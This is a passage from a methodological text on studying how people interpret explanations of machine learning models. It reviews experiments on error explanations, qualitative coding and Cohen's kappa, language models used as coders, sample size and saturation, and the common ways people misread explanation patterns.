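Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations didn't improve people's ability to find mistakes in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't support this because it had no condition without explanations. They also describe an earlier study of familiar digits, by Kenny and colleagues, that did have one. In that study, people who saw similar examples still recognised the model's mistakes, but rated them as less incorrect than people without the examples did. An explanation pattern could have the same effect by making an error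 seem reasonable.

Most people can recognise a bedroom, so an interviewer can usually expect them to notice the 22 real mistakes in the sofa example. With medical scans or mushrooms, participants without training are unlikely to recognise a wrong label, so the interviewer may have to tell them which label is correct.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers images that a classifier had got wrong, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the wrong label the classifier had chosen. Seeing visual explanations lowered their average accuracy by roughly 10%. This may be because the explanations showed where in the image the classifier found its evidence, but not what it mistook the object for. The result gives reason to doubt the common assumption that explanations do no harm.

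Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, found a large improvement after people had seen examples of errors. Their 46 participants had technical backgrounds, but most had little experience of explainable AI. A neural network had sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices, and participants saw explanations of its outputs from either LIME (24 people) or SHAP (22 people). Jalali and colleagues replaced feature names such as "crime rate" with codes, because people in a trial run had relied on what the names meant to them.

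Participants first studied one home from each price class, each with an explanation. They then answered questions about two new homes that the network had misclassified, and predicted the network's output for each. Next, they saw explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactuals, and answered the same questions about the two homes again.

| | Before seeing errors and counterfactuals | After |
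|---|---|---|
| LIME: fully correct participants | 4 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| SHAP: fully correct participants | 7 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| LIME: correct predictions of the output | 20 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| SHAP: correct predictions of the output | 15 of 44 | 23 of 44 |

Before they received the extra material, participants given SHAP explanations predicted the network's output correctly 34% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three classes would. Many gave the home's true class instead of the class the network predicted.

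It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new explanations, because participants had already thought about both homes once and no group repeated the questions without new material. The errors and counterfactuals also appeared together, so either could have caused it. And a participant can correctly predict that the network will call a medium-priced home cheap without understanding why. Still, the study suggests that a few explained errors are worth including in the material for the sofa rule, provided the test uses other photographs.

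### Descriptions of groups of errors

A person or a program can describe what a group of errors has in common instead of explaining one error at a time. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) tested descriptions made by concept induction, which looks for concepts that fit one set of examples but not another. Their program used the objects marked in each image and a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories to produce lists of up to seven concepts.

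In the first experiment, people saw two groups of images, such as bedrooms and parks, and chose which of two lists was more accurate. The analysis covered 296 people. They preferred lists written by humans to the program's lists 87% of the time, and preferred the program's lists to semi-random ones also 87% of the time. The researchers made the semi-random lists by mixing the two groups of images before running the program. The classifier was hypothetical, so the experiment included no model errors.

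The second experiment used the real errors of classifiers that identified 16 kinds of scene. It compared human lists with the program's and left out the semi-random ones. A hundred people saw two groups of images, such as scenes wrongly classified as kitchens and scenes correctly rejected as kitchens, and decided which group a list described. The measure was d′, which separates the ability to tell two groups apart from a habit of favouring one answer. A score of 0 means no ability to tell them apart. The program's lists scored between 1.68 and 2.06, and the human lists between 3.05 and 15.31. Values above about 4 mean almost no mistakes, so 15.31 shows little beyond near-perfect performance.

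Widmer and colleagues conclude that the program could help analysts detect errors. But a person can match the word "microwave" to the group of photographs with microwaves in it without knowing why the classifier failed. The human lists have a further weakness as explanations, because their writers looked at the photographs, whereas the classifiers received only tags naming the objects. A writer could correctly mention something nobody had tagged, which would help participants identify the group but could not have influenced the classifier.

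*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents PREMISE, an algorithm that links combinations of features to whether a prediction was right or wrong, whereas a POEM pattern links a concept to the prediction itself. PREMISE works on text. In one test on questions about images, it found that questions containing both "how" and "many" were associated with wrong answers, which suggests that the model had trouble counting.

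PREMISE chooses patterns by how much they shorten a description of the data. For example, 30 of the 180 images that follow the sofa rule have a visible bed. Telling someone which 30 takes log₂ C(180, 30), or about 113 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the person already knows which 27 predictions count as wrong, and that a bed is visible in 22 of those images and in 8 of the other 153. Identifying the images with beds then takes only log₂ C(27, 22) + log₂ C(153, 8), or about 59 bits. PREMISE keeps a pattern if it saves more bits than it takes to describe the pattern itself and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance.

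"Sofa and visible bed" would be a more useful pattern for finding errors than "sofa" alone. But it would cover both the 14 bedrooms that contain a sofa and the 8 beds that look like sofas, so a participant would still have to work out which cause applied. PREMISE finds correlations, and a pattern of errors can also come from the labels. When Hedderich and colleagues applied it to a model that finds names in text, some patterns contained words such as "God" and "Jesus". These patterns came from Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names.

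They also tested whether the patterns could help improve that model by training it further on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns. This raised its F1 score from 0.61 to 0.67, whereas randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62. The patterns therefore helped find useful training examples, but this is weaker evidence about what caused the errors, since extra training can correct an error even if the words in the pattern didn't produce it. Hedderich and colleagues interpreted the patterns themselves and did not test whether other people would infer the right reasons from them.

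## From transcripts to findings: coding, agreement and sample size

A researcher can score the answer sheets in minutes using a key, but has to interpret what participants said during hours of sessions. A finding such as "most participants thought the model needed a sofa" depends on somebody's decision about what each person meant. Other researchers can check those decisions only if the team writes down how it made them.

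### Dividing the talk into statements

The transcript should keep hesitations and false starts, because a coder can learn more from "ninety percent of, um, of the sofa ones" than from a tidied sentence. It should also show what was on the screen and which remarks followed a probe, since prompted remarks are weaker evidence.

The researcher then divides the transcript into statements, each containing one claim. Suppose a participant says, "There's a sofa, so it says living room. It has to." The first sentence is a fair use of the rule, but the second wrongly claims that a sofa guarantees the label. A coder who treated them as one statement would have to ignore one of these claims. Coders still need to see the surrounding talk, because "It has to" is unclear on its own. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, warn that the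 way researchers segment data can alter its meaning. Two people coding the same transcript should agree on the divisions first so that they judge the same statements.

Coding means attaching a short label to each statement. The researcher groups the labels into broader findings and then searches all the transcripts for contrary cases, because it's easy to remember only the quotations that fit. For example, a participant might say early on that the model "needs" a sofa to classify a room as a living room, but later show no surprise when it classifies a room without one that way. The participant may have been using "needs" loosely.

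### A codebook made from the answer key

A researcher who wants to count how many people misread the rule can fix the codes in advance. Braun and Clarke, in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, list what a codebook usually contains: a label and definition for each code, instructions for recognising it, exclusions and examples. The codes for the sofa rule can come from the answer key.

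| Code | Apply it when the participant | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Says what the rule reports about the model, or what it leaves open | Merely repeating the rule's words |
| Partial | Gets part of it right and leaves the rest unclear | Any claim that the rule doesn't support |
| Scope error | Draws a conclusion that the rule doesn't support | Claims only about rooms, not the model |
| Prior belief | Relies on knowledge of rooms instead of the rule | Any claim about what the model does |
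| No answer | Gives no reading at all | "You can't tell from this", which may be correct |

Here are three invented statements:

1. "When it finds a sofa it nearly always says living room, but I've no idea what it does with the other photos."
2. "No sofa, no living room. That's how it decides."
3. "Ninety percent sounds about right, most people keep their sofa in the living room."

Statement 1 is correct. Statement 2 is a scope error because the model often predicts "living room" without a sofa. Statement 3 is harder to code. The participant correctly reads the 90% as a share of sofas, not of living rooms, but checks it against homes they know, when it describes how often the model gives a label. Under the codebook this is a prior belief, though a second coder could reasonably choose "partial".

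Five codes are too few to describe every misreading. "Ninety percent of the rooms the model calls living rooms have a sofa" and Statement 2 are both scope errors, but correcting them would take different explanations. The team can try the codebook on a few transcripts, add a subcode for each distinct mistake, and freeze the codebook before coding the rest.

### Thematic analysis

Fixed codes are less useful for finding out what people think a rule is or what they want from it. Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis suits those questions better. A single researcher can get to know the transcripts, code them, build themes from the codes, then review, name and write up the themes. The researcher can split, merge or rename codes throughout, which is why Braun and Clarke consider a fixed codebook incompatible with the method.

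Braun and Clarke distinguish a theme from a topic. "What participants said about the 90%" is a topic, because the remarks may have nothing else in common. A theme has a central idea, such as "the rule as a promise". One participant might be indignant when the model calls a room with a sofa a bedroom, another might say that 90% is good enough to rely on, and a third might make excuses for the exceptions. Researchers can't use the answer key to mark any of these remarks right or wrong, but together the remarks would suggest that people take the rule as a promise when it only describes a tendency.

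A study can use both methods, counting scope errors with the codebook and describing the promise theme with thematic analysis. But reporting that "six people saw the rule as a promise" would be misleading, because the researcher built the theme from selected remarks and never asked the other participants about it.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To check the codebook, two coders independently label the same 100 statements, preferably without knowing how the participants scored. Suppose they decide only whether each statement contains a scope error.

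| | Coder B: scope error | Coder B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: scope error | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: none | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 statements, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each coder finds a scope error in 40% of the statements, so if they assigned the label at random at that rate, both would say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both would say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

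**κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58**

There is no firm standard for how good 0.58 is. A widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 calls it "moderate", while UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls the same band "fair". McDonald and colleagues note that Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, writing about a related measure, gives 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so 0.58 would be too low by his standard.

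Kappa also depends on how common the code is. Suppose each coder again sees a scope error in 10 statements where the other doesn't, but both see one in only 5 statements and neither does in the remaining 75. They still agree on 80 statements, but chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22. Kappa can therefore be low for a rare misreading even if the coders disagree no more often than they do on a common one, so researchers should also publish the four counts behind it (both coders, neither, only the first, only the second).

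The 20 disagreements are worth reading. If many resemble the remark about where people keep their sofas, the boundary between "scope error" and "prior belief" is probably unclear. The coders can rewrite the definitions, but they should then measure agreement on new statements because they will have already discussed the old ones.

Kappa requires a fixed list of items for both coders to judge, and there is no such list when each coder reads the transcripts and writes down the misreadings they find. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* uses any-2 agreement for discovery studies of this kind. Here, that is the number of misreadings on both coders' lists divided by the number on at least one. If one coder lists eight misreadings, the other lists six, and five appear on both lists, the agreement is 5/9, or 56%.

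### When agreement is the wrong test

Braun and Clarke reject agreement as a test of reflexive analysis. They treat the researcher's own perspective as a resource for interpreting what people say, so they use a second coder to deepen the interpretation rather than to reach consensus. McDonald and colleagues add that agreement matters little when codes are only a step towards themes, and that striving for it can make researchers less sensitive to nuance. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* objects to teams that use statistics only to check agreement among their own members, without asking whether outsiders could apply the codebook, and warns that this risks "creating the illusion of rigor".

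On the other side, *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that checking agreement can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues see a strong case for it when findings depend on counts, and consider it useful when coders apply predetermined codes. Both conditions hold for the scope-error codebook. Readers would learn very little from a kappa for "the rule as a promise", but if a study reports that seven of nine people misread the rule, they need to know whether another coder would have counted five.

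Researchers don't always separate claims based on interpretation from claims based on agreement between coders. McDonald and colleagues found that only about one in nine qualitative papers at two major conferences on human-computer interaction and collaborative work between 2016 and 2018 reported an agreement statistic. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) drew on 919 later publications that cite the guidelines from that earlier paper, and found that a commitment to interpretation often appears alongside expectations about agreement and validation. They would prefer researchers to show how they reached their understanding.

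Thematic analysis still needs some check. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) suggests one for its own method, which is that anyone who has mastered the language should be able to see whether things look the way the analyst says they do. Readers can't do this from a few chosen quotations. They need the transcripts. The mushroom researchers in Kraków published theirs, but few studies do.

### Language models as coders

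A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of statements faster than human coders can. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 repeat the manual coding of audio transcripts in physics education. After they tuned the prompts and settings, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. Tuning can inflate agreement on the transcripts used for it, so a team using this approach should calculate kappa on separate transcripts.

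Agreement with humans may also be the wrong target. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained human coders and five language models apply a 72-code codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers' conversations with an AI system. A message could have several codes, so Liu and colleagues measured agreement between two coders as the number of codes they shared divided by the number that either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between humans, but only 0.30 between humans and models.

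By the usual standard, the language models did badly. But an education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human-model pairs where the researcher had a preference, they preferred the human set 265 times and the language model's set 250 times. The humans had held three rounds of discussion before they started coding, while the language models had only the written codebook, so some of the agreement among the humans may reflect habits they never wrote down.

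Those habits could also be mistaken, so two coders can reach a good kappa by making the same mistake. The humans agreed fairly well on when to use the code "Entire Lesson Planning" (0.50). But when only one of two code sets included it, the expert endorsed it 56% of the time if a language model had applied it and 32% of the time if a human had.

This is one expert's judgement, and another might have preferred the human coding. The three language models that did best also assigned more codes per message than the humans did, so the expert may simply have liked fuller coding. Individual models also differed widely from the average. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37%.

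The language models did worst on codes that depended on an unstated intention. The expert endorsed "Tiered Scaffolding" in 86% of the disputed cases where a human had applied it and 27% of those where a language model had. Scope errors may pose the same difficulty, because someone who says "sofa means living room" doesn't say whether they mean the classifier or rooms themselves. Assigning a code too often would also inflate any count based on it, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models over-predicted some categories by more than five to one.

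A team could accept the codes a language model is confident about and have humans code the rest. Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with human coders rose from 17% at its lowest level of stated confidence to 83% at its highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement hardly changed between confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.9, so researchers first need to test whether confidence predicts agreement on their own codebook. In a comprehension study, they can also check the codes against participants' answers to scored questions, which Liu and colleagues didn't have. If a language model codes someone as thinking the classifier needs a sofa, that person should usually have got the scope question wrong. Humans should read the cases where the code and the answer don't match.

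### What nine participants can show

The 100 statements in the kappa example might come from only nine people, and one talkative participant could supply 25 of them. To estimate how common a misreading is, the researcher should count people rather than statements.

Suppose seven of nine misread the rule, or 78%. The simplest textbook confidence interval would run from 51% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval stays within 0 and 100%, which makes it a better choice for small samples. For an observed share p̂ among n people, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

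**[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

If seven of nine participants share a misreading, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 94%, so the misreading might affect nearly everyone or slightly less than half of people. With 70 of 90, the interval would be 68% to 85%. Both ranges assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the researcher cares about, and volunteers seldom are.

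Comparisons between small groups are just as uncertain. For example, seven of nine lay users and four of nine developers might misread the rule. If the two groups were equally prone to the mistake, a gap at least that big would still arise about a third of the time.

Nine sessions are much better at revealing that a misreading exists. If a share p of people hold it, the probability that at least one of n participants does is:

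**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With nine participants, the chance of seeing a misreading at least once is about 96% if 30% of people hold it and 61% if 10% do. Raising the 61% to 95% would take 29 sessions. Not seeing a misreading proves little, since one held by 28% of people would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of nine sessions.

These figures assume that everyone who holds a misreading reveals it and that the coder notices. If that happens only half the time, the chance of finding a misreading held by 30% falls from 96% to 77%. Good probes can therefore improve detection as much as extra participants.

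Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, object to using such formulas to set a sample size. The formulas require a random sample and a known prevalence, which researchers rarely have before they start, and Hennink and Kaiser say the result can give a study false scientific authority. Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, argue that every common way of fixing the number in advance rests on questionable assumptions. These are good reasons not to claim that a study needs exactly 29 interviews, but researchers can still use the formula to work out what a study of a given size could easily have missed.

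### Claims of saturation

Many researchers justify the size of their interview studies by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Xuan and colleagues gave this kind of reason for stopping at nine interviews about credit decisions.

The most familiar evidence comes from a 2006 study by Guest, Bunce and Johnson. Braun and Clarke recount in *To saturate or not to saturate?* that 94% of the codes that applied to many of its interviews had appeared within the first six, and 97% within twelve. Guest and colleagues had a fairly narrow aim and asked similar participants similar questions, and they doubted how far the result would generalise. Later researchers often cite it without mentioning those doubts, sometimes as proof that twelve interviews are enough.

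Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 16 tests of saturation in interviews. Apart from a few outliers, saturation came after 9 to 17 interviews, averaging 12 or 13. Most of the tests involved similar participants and focused questions, mainly about health. A study of the sofa rule with lay users would be at least as focused, but one that also included developers and lawyers would not.

Understanding a code also takes more interviews than finding it once. In a 2017 study by Hennink and colleagues, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but understanding what people meant by them took 16 to 24. Percentages like 91% are shares of the codes found in the full set of interviews, so they don't account for misreadings that never came up.

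Researchers often don't explain how they established saturation. Hennink and Kaiser describe a review of health research in which researchers who claimed saturation never supported the claim with their own procedures. Some researchers stop after three interviews in a row without a new code, but three interviews have a 73% chance of missing a misreading held by one person in ten. A study of explanation patterns could list which misreadings first appeared in each session, so that readers can judge whether the list had stopped growing.

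Braun and Clarke reject data saturation altogether for reflexive analysis. They argue that codes come from the researcher's interpretation of the data, so a further reading can always produce another one. This objection is much weaker for a list of mistakes about the sofa rule, because the answer key limits what counts as a mistake.

### Combining interviews with an experiment

Interviews are a good way to find misreadings, but researchers can't reliably estimate from them how common each one is. They often follow the interviews with a larger scored test, as Xuan and colleagues did in their work on credit decisions. The wrong options in the test can closely follow participants' own wording of each misreading.

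How many participants the test needs depends on its purpose. If about 30% of people hold a misreading, researchers need roughly 320 participants to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. To compare two wordings of the rule, they have to decide how large a difference would matter. If one wording misleads 45% of readers and the other 30%, about 160 people per wording give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. New participants should take the test, because the original ones may have learned from the interviews.

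The researcher may also need more interviews to explain the test results. Suppose the new wording reduces scope errors but makes people worse at predicting the model. Soon after the test, the researcher could interview six people who got the scope question right and six who got it wrong, with their answers in front of them. Because these twelve were chosen by their scores, the researcher can't use them to estimate how common any misreading is, but the interviews may help explain why people who read the rule more carefully made worse predictions with it.

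## Recurring misreadings of patterns

Researchers who plan to code scope errors and prior beliefs need to know which mistakes to expect. Five kinds either turn up in studies with participants or follow easily from the form of an explanation. This is how each might sound from someone looking at the sofa rule:

| Misreading | Invented remark | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "If" read as "only if" | "There's no sofa, so it won't pick 'living room'." | 170 of the 350 living-room predictions had no attributed sofa |
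| The model taken for the world | "So nine out of ten sofas are in living rooms." | The 90% counts the model's labels |
| A belief in place of the pattern | "It'll be the TV, really. Living rooms have TVs." | The rule doesn't mention a television |
| Another name for the same thing | "It goes by cushions." | A sofa without cushions could also meet the condition |
| A misread display | "Support is only 20%, so the rule is usually wrong." | Support is how often the condition applies |

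The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from local explanations or from models that work on text or tables.

### "If" read as "only if"

People who think the model predicts "living room" only when there is a sofa have mistaken a nearly sufficient condition for a necessary one. Logicians call the inference from "no sofa" to "not a living room" denying the antecedent.

Everyday speech encourages this mistake. A parent who says "If you eat your peas, you can have ice cream" also means that there will be no ice cream otherwise, although that doesn't strictly follow from the sentence. People who read an explanation pattern this way are applying a habit that usually works.

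There is little direct evidence of how common the mistake is with explanation patterns. Xuan and colleagues found that most people draw definite conclusions about things an explanation leaves open, but they didn't ask participants what a model does when a rule's condition isn't met. Researchers could try printing the missing count beside the rule or showing several rules for the same class, though both remedies still need testing. A reader who sees "if television then living room" under the sofa rule has a reason to doubt that the model needs a sofa to predict "living room".

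### The model taken for the world

The sofa rule describes the model, though it is easy to misread as a fact about homes. Even if the dataset labels all 20 exceptions as living rooms, only 173 of the 200 sofa images (87%) have that label, so the 90% doesn't describe the rooms themselves.

Mistaking a regularity in a model for a cause in the world can do more harm. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) cites research on pneumonia patients in which a history of asthma predicted a lower risk of death. A likely reason is that hospitals treat patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor who concluded that asthma protects people might send home the patients who most need care. Even researchers can blur the distinction. Qu and colleagues write at one point that "having asthma lowers the risk of death", which is a claim about patients rather than the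 model.

In think-aloud sessions for *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), people judged explanations of a model by what they knew about the world. The hour-long sessions were with 14 students and concerned an AI that estimated house prices. The explanations were tables of multipliers. For example, a multiplier of $17,000 for bathrooms added $34,000 to the estimate for a two-bathroom house. The global explanation used the same multipliers for every house. Two other explanations had separate multipliers for houses above and below 2,500 square feet, and a local explanation had new multipliers for each house.

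Most participants wanted the multipliers to vary. One said it was "not very realistic" for them to be the same for different types of house. This was a fair criticism of the global explanation, which missed the AI's estimates by $68,000 on average, compared with $32,000 for the local explanation. But the participant based it on how houses are priced, not on those errors.

Of two other participants, one expected extra living space to add less to the price of a house that was already large, while the other thought it made sense for extra space to add more in bigger houses, because the land would cost more. In the explanation, another 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the estimate for a smaller house and $215,000 for a larger one. If people can find a reason for either result, their saying that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that they have learned anything about the model.

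Bo and colleagues suspect that some participants also confused the AI with its explanation. But they had deliberately presented the two as one system, and they didn't count how often participants confused them.

Reading a local explanation causally can lead to even stranger conclusions. For one 66-year-old house, the multiplier for bathrooms was minus $2,200. An owner who read this as a causal effect would conclude that removing a bathroom would raise the sale price.

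Data scientists can also mistake a fault in the data for a fact about people. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, along with charts explaining the model. Before training it, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the higher earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values, so the model's predictions jumped at age 38. When asked about the relationship between age and income, four of the 11 identified the problem.

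The other seven may have missed the jump or thought it reflected something real about 38-year-olds, and the published count doesn't separate these cases. The question may also have influenced their answers, because it asked about age and income rather than the model's output, much as the main question in the Kraków study asked about mushrooms.

None of these studies compared ways of preventing the confusion. One simple option to try would be naming the model in the rule itself ("when there is a sofa, this model usually picks 'living room'").

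### A belief in place of an odd pattern

A study can't use the sofa rule to test whether people replace a pattern with what they already believe, because the rule matches their beliefs. Suppose instead that a model trained on hotel photographs produces the pattern "if sofa then bedroom". Some participants may remember it the wrong way round. Others may decide that the model confuses sofas with beds, when the real reason for the pattern is that many hotel bedrooms have a sofa.

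Qu and colleagues studied such patterns in text by training a simple classifier for each of five product categories to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Some of the most predictive words seemed to predict the opposite of what one would expect. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because people write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" predicted a negative review of car products, because buyers tend to mention the fit only when something doesn't fit.

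They then recruited 300 people online and showed each four puzzling words. For each word, participants decided whether it pointed to positive or negative reviews, listed situations in which reviewers might use it that way, and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because leaving out any of these words made the classifier significantly worse.

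The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of six conditions. One group had no help. The other five groups each saw one of the following: example reviews (25 positive and 25 negative), common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and negative, the pie chart with the examples, or the pie chart with the phrases.

Without help, participants chose the right direction 50% of the time. They chose it and also accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time. Guessing would produce the same figures. The table shows where each kind of help led to a statistically significant improvement.

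| Help | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The people who saw only the pie chart were most like readers of a POEM pattern, since they saw a percentage without a reason for it. They accepted the odd association but were no better than the group without help at thinking of situations that fitted it. Qu and colleagues worry that numbers alone could lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it. Only the phrases and pie chart together improved all three measures.

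The list of situations is a weaker measure of understanding than it looks, because a situation counted as valid if it fitted the direction the participant had chosen, even if the classifier had learned the opposite. Someone who wrongly thought that "problems" pointed to negative reviews could write "the zip had problems" and get full credit. The three coders also agreed only moderately on which situations were valid (kappa = 0.58), and one of them then coded the rest alone.

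The 50% is also hard to interpret. Some of the words seemed to mean the opposite of what they predicted, while others had no obvious direction. People may have done worse than chance on the first kind and better than chance on the second. The group without help was never told the pattern, so the result shows that people can't guess odd patterns, not that they misread patterns they have been shown.

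A 2022 experiment by Schuff and colleagues, cited by Qu and colleagues, comes closer to showing people replacing an explanation with their own. The researchers highlighted random words in reviews as though they had determined the predicted sentiment, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered. The highlights were local explanations, however, and because the words were random, there was no real reason for participants to find.

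Participants in the main study could also reason well about odd words. Most of the 3,447 situations they listed were simple examples, but in 56 they considered why a reviewer would mention something at all. One participant observed that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works," which is the kind of reasoning that explains why "fit" is a bad sign.

Researchers can identify odd patterns before a study begins. Qu and colleagues had a language model estimate whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and asked five people to judge each word. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.91. A similar check on image patterns could help researchers include in a study some patterns that contradict common sense, though it would need its own comparison with human judgements. For the hotel pattern, the equivalent of the best remedy would be to show the share of sofa images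 that the model labels "bedroom", along with a few typical photographs grouped by what they have in common.

### One region, several names

A pattern's concept has to be named, and people can choose different words for the same part of an image. POEM assigns the word "sofa" automatically. Someone who saw only the highlighted regions might call them "seating", "cushions" or "grey fabric", and would then expect different things of the model. For example, a person who says "seating" will probably think the concept includes dining chairs.

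Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to name what a bird classifier responds to. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small extra network that reproduced the classifier's scores using only five internal features. For each photograph, they kept the features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species and made a heatmap of where each one responded. This produced about 1,500 heatmaps from 691 photographs. The annotators sorted the heatmaps for each species into groups and named each group. They didn't have to recognise the species, and could leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them.

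For most heatmaps, either all five annotators gave a name or none did. They left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed for most species, often because the highlighted area lay on the background or at the edge of the photograph.

The annotators also sorted the heatmaps in similar ways. When the researchers paired each group with its closest counterpart from another annotator, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into paired groups. This rose to 91% when one group could match several smaller ones.

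But the names agreed much less. In the one-to-one pairs, the two names meant the same thing for only 57% of the heatmaps, even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. For 98%, the names either meant the same thing or one covered the other, as "wing" covers "open wing". So most disagreements were about how broad the name should be, which is a milder problem than one person seeing a wing where another sees a foot.

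The name an annotator gives a group of heatmaps can change a global explanation. In one annotator's summary, the classifier recognised 88% of the black-capped vireos by "eye" alone. For this species, the names that annotators gave to matched groups agreed exactly for only 35% of the heatmaps, so another annotator could easily have reported that the classifier uses the head. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the meanings of the labels aren't consistent across annotators and "should not be trusted".

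Nobody checked whether the classifier responds to the eye or to the whole head, so we can't tell from the study which annotator was right. There might be no single right answer, because on average only about half of a feature's named heatmaps belonged to its most common group. Any single name would therefore misdescribe many of the heatmaps. POEM has the same problem because it gives each filter one concept.

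A later study, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), had participants name image regions for two recognition tasks. The researchers again found significant agreement among the concepts, and therefore among the global explanations built from them. This is encouraging for building a shared vocabulary, but people can agree on a name that doesn't match what the model responds to.

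Supplying the names is one way to reduce the variation. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people explanations of a bird classifier's output for individual photographs. They tested heatmaps, bar charts of concepts, and prototypes, which are important image regions taken from the training photographs. Each came as a static picture or with one of three interactive tools. One tool, the overlay, showed the name of the nearest part of the bird when participants pointed at a heatmap or prototype. Participants rated explanations with overlays as significantly easier to connect to the photograph than all the other versions. Overlays give everyone the same name, but the designers choose it and can still get it wrong. The explanations were also mock-ups, so the study couldn't test the names against a real model.

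### Charts and tables read wrongly

Some people get an explanation wrong because they misunderstand the display. They might confuse the three percentages in a POEM pattern, for example, and charts can be misread in more ways.

The static concept charts confused 16 of the 24 participants in Panigrahi and colleagues' sessions. The charts showed each concept's importance as a bar and crossed out concepts that weren't in the photograph. A similar chart for rooms might cross out "bed" because the photograph has no bed, but a reader could easily think that beds don't matter to the model.

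Six participants reached a more accurate reading by using a tool that let them edit the photograph. They could change the colour of a wing, for instance, and see how the chart and the prediction changed. One said this helped them understand what the crossing-out was for. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part of the bird at a time and changed it back before trying another, as an experimenter would.

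The same tool overwhelmed 12 of the 24 participants. It offered two options for each of six parts, making 64 possible birds, and several bars could move at once. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time. Their evidence comes from about two minutes' use of each explanation, and some participants wanted longer. A real classifier might also respond to edits less tidily than a mock-up does.

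Line charts should be easier. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built an interactive system around generalised additive models (GAMs), partly because they thought that people needed only to be able to read a line chart to understand one. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

**predicted price = β₀ + f₁(living area) + f₂(age) + …**

Here β₀ is a fixed starting value and each f is a curve. Suppose the starting value is $300,000, and for a particular house the curve for living area adds $20,000 and the curve for age subtracts $15,000. If these are the only two features, the prediction is $305,000. The curves are the whole model, so the explanation can't be inaccurate.

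In a study by Kaur and colleagues, six data scientists worked with a GAM and five with SHAP charts of a different model. All 11 received a tutorial, yet few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One group did better than the other, but some participants in both groups misused their tool.

The researchers had planted several problems in the data, and participants missed many of them. Two features contained the same information about education, which split its importance between them and made each look less important than education really was. Three of the 11 participants noticed this. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. A model of rooms could similarly split importance between "sofa" and "cushion" if they nearly always appeared together.

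Participants did better on other tasks. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but the researchers had asked them about this directly and they didn't need a chart to answer. Eight suggested improvements after studying local explanations of 20 misclassified people.

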